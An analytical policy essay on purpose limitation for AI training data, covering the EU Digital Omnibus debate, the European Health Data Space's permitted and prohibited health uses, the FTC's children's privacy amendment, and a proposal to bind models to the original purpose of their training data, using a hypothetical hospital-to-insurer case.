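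Some think the Council has been too timid. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued in June that the governments were cutting the binding text and moving the substance into the preamble. This would leave its interpretation to regulators, whose strict readings were the reason for reform. The criticism of the June draft is fair, because much of the detail about balancing interests is in the preamble.

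### The case against it

Max Schrems's group noyb calls the October text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In *AI* (2026), noyb objects that the text would cover data people entered decades ago and data about people who were never customers of an AI company. The group expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data and have the money to use it. If so, the change would do little for European competitiveness.

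noyb overstates the case when it claims that AI processing would automatically be lawful, since the balancing test would remain. But a company that cites an article written especially for AI will start that test in a stronger position, and the Cologne court has already given Meta's interest extra weight because of what lawmakers wrote in the AI Act. noyb is also right that the right to object, which the Council presents as a safeguard, already exists.

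noyb also writes that Germany supported the text. Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's main complaints concerned trade secrets and cookies, so its vote is not good evidence that it opposes the AI clause.

Data protection authorities focused on the definition of personal data. White reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". A narrower concept would free more datasets from purpose limitation. The Council's separate article could have some of the same effect. For example, if a hospital sent coded records to a developer that could not identify the patients, the developer would have no duty to respect the purpose for which the patients had provided their data.

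More than 130 civil society groups and unions called the package the largest reduction of digital rights the EU has attempted. According to noyb, the Commission used a fast-track procedure and did not assess the package's effect on fundamental rights.

The supporters are most persuasive on research that needs old records and produces results others can check. They are less persuasive on general commercial training, where the change mainly helps companies avoid an awkward question about purpose. A definition of research that requires independent work and verifiable results would separate the two fairly well. A note from the Council of the EU proposed both conditions, along with a contribution to the public interest.

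### A list of permitted health uses

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will require hospitals, insurers and other holders of health data to make that data available for secondary use, but only for listed purposes. Nobody has to assess whether the new purpose resembles the one the data was collected for.

Public bodies can use the data for public health, policymaking and official statistics. Other applicants, including companies, can use them for health education, improving care and scientific research on health. Under the regulation, this research includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems and those in medical devices. The research must aim to benefit the people who will use the results, such as patients and health professionals.

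The regulation also lists prohibited uses:

- decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data
- job offers, or worse terms for insurance, credit and other services
- advertising and marketing
- products likely to cause harm, such as tobacco or weapons
- activities that conflict with national ethical rules

An applicant must get a permit from a national health data access body and describe what it intends to do. The permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once. Users work in a secure environment, as Foresight's team did, and may take out only results that do not contain personal data. They normally receive anonymised data, and get pseudonymised data only if they can justify it. The largest companies can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for prohibited uses.

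People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their minds later. The opt-out applies only to permits that an access body grants afterwards, so it does not remove a record from a project already under way or from a model that project has trained. Countries may override the opt-out by law for certain important public purposes.

It is too early to know how well this will work. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use apply to most types of data only from March 2029, and to some, including genetic data, from March 2031.

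Under this system, Foresight's developers would have had to describe the model to a public body before training it, rather than to a board within their own consortium. That body might well have approved the project, since training an algorithm to predict illness is clearly on the list. The researchers could also have described their aims more honestly, because they would not have had to stretch a narrow purpose by connecting everything to COVID-19.

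A list has drawbacks. Lawmakers have to guess which uses will matter, and "scientific research" covers a great deal. Permits can also be slow to obtain. The ban on insurance decisions applies only to data obtained through the system, so the list would not apply if patients gave their recordings directly to the hospital, as in the imagined case. It is also unclear whether the ban would apply to a model trained on data from the system if the model contained no personal data and left the secure environment.

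### Separate consent for children's data

The United States has no general law of this kind, but the FTC addressed AI training when it amended its children's online privacy rule in 2025. The rule already required services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The amended rule also requires separate consent before disclosing that information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing it to train or develop AI is not integral. The amendment took effect in June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

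A parent can therefore let a child use a drawing app without letting the app's owner give the drawings to an AI company. If the same rule had covered adults in 2014, OkCupid would have had to ask its users before giving their photos to Clarifai, however broad its privacy policy was.

The requirement for separate consent covers disclosure, so it may not apply to an operator that trains its own model, as Everalbum did. That operator would still need the parent's general consent and would have to describe the use in its notice. The rule also bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely, which makes them less likely to find a new use for it years later.

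### How the hospital's model escapes the existing rules

Neither a list of uses nor a separate consent settles what happens to a model after training. In the case of the imagined hospital, several existing rules apply somewhere between the patients and the insurer, but none of them blocks the change of purpose:

| Step | Existing rule | Why the reuse can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital collects the recordings | GDPR purpose limitation | The stated purpose is genuine, and at this point the hospital is keeping to it |
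| The hospital trains the model | GDPR research presumption | Research is allowed, and anonymised data need no permission at all |
| The insurer receives the model or the dataset | None, if both are anonymous | Purpose limitation covers only personal data |
| The insurer scores an applicant's voice | GDPR rules on consent and sensitive data | The applicant agrees, because refusing may mean getting no policy |
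| The insurer sets a price | AI Act duties for health and life insurance, from December 2027 | The duties concern the system's quality and oversight, not the original purpose of its training data |

The insurer's legal position is weakest on the applicant's consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a regulator could find that an applicant who had no real choice did not freely consent. But somebody would have to complain, and the applicant may not know that the insurer predicted a psychiatric illness.

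The example also assumes that the hospital can make voice recordings anonymous, which is difficult because a voice can identify a person. If the recordings are not anonymous, the GDPR still covers the dataset, and the insurer would have trouble obtaining it lawfully. The case for a gap in the law is stronger for the model, which may contain no recording that anyone could recover.

### Two rules that would bind the model

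Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's definition of purpose limitation for models, an organisation may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. The insurer could not use the hospital's model, either alone or as part of its risk formula.

Purpose limitation for training datasets deals with the other route, in which the insurer obtains the anonymised data and trains its own model. A developer would have to prove why the data was originally collected, then train and use the model for that purpose. This obligation, which the paper calls backward accountability, would begin when training started, even if the data had been anonymous for years.

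The paper argues that medical research depends on volunteers' trust, and that fewer people may take part if their recordings could later help an insurer turn applicants away. It also argues that whoever holds the model has power over people who never volunteered. On this view, the law should act before an insurer scores anyone, because people seldom find out in time and rarely sue over a single score.

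The two definitions allow use only for the original purposes, but the explanation that follows them refers to "compatible purposes" for training data. The stricter rule would stop developers from adapting a model of depression to detect dementia, while a compatibility rule might allow this and bring back the vague test that the paper criticises.

A broad purpose could also defeat the strict rule. The paper gives "medical care" as an example of a purpose, and a health insurer could argue that assessing risk is part of paying for medical care. Kornweitz's problem of who defines a system's purpose therefore remains even when the model is bound. A regulator would have to insist on narrower descriptions of purpose.

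### Whether anyone could enforce it

Requiring developers to prove the source of their data would make enforcement easier. Regulators now have to discover that someone misused a dataset, usually without access to it. Under the proposal, a developer that could not document the data's original purpose would be breaking the rule for that reason alone. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also propose that developers register models that could be put to high-risk secondary uses, whatever the models were built for.

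Registration would help regulate a hospital, which has an ethics committee and a reputation to protect, but it would do less about a company that hides a model inside its own software. A model's parameters don't reliably show where they came from, and a developer can train a new model on the outputs of an old one. To check an insurer, inspectors would need training records, contracts and the right to test its system. Even then, they might find that the insurer had bought its risk formula from a supplier abroad.

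The rule still has some use despite these problems. Large insurers employ compliance staff and undergo audits, and many would avoid a model they could not lawfully use. The rule would probably work best where the data come from one known source and the likely users are already regulated.

The rule would work badly for general-purpose language models. People wrote the pages in a web-scraped dataset for millions of different reasons, and no developer could prove them all. Read literally, the rule would prohibit most training of these models. Some critics would welcome that, but it is a much larger decision than protecting psychiatric patients, and legislators who want to make it should do so openly.

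### Open models and the cost to research

A researcher who publishes a model's parameters cannot choose who downloads them. Since the proposal would limit transfers to the original purpose, publishing the hospital's model would be hard to justify. A licence could forbid insurers to use the model, but they could still download and use it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier see the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models as part of the problem, because the exemptions make uncontrolled reuse easier.

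A transfer limit would also reduce the benefits of openness. Other scientists can test a published model on their own patients and find errors its developers missed. The hospital could instead let approved researchers run the model on its computers, much as NHS England does with data. That would keep out most insurers, but small universities and researchers in poorer countries might have to wait for access or do without it.

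The change to Article 89 could do more harm. If models developed in research could be used only in research, a hospital might develop a good test for depression from old records and then be unable to offer it to patients. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier surely do not intend this, since they describe such medical uses as beneficial. Their rule would need to allow research models to be used in care while barring unrelated commercial uses.

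They expect the rule to help research overall by giving volunteers a reason to trust it. That is plausible for studies that recruit people, though they do not measure how many more would take part. The argument is less relevant to records that researchers obtain without asking anyone.

A narrower rule could borrow the health data regulation's list of prohibited uses and apply it to every model trained on the data. The hospital could then publish its model, and other researchers could adapt it to dementia. An insurer that used the model to set premiums would break the law, wherever it got its copy. The rule would not control many unexpected uses, but inspectors would need to prove only what the insurer did with the model, not reconstruct the purpose of every record used to train it.
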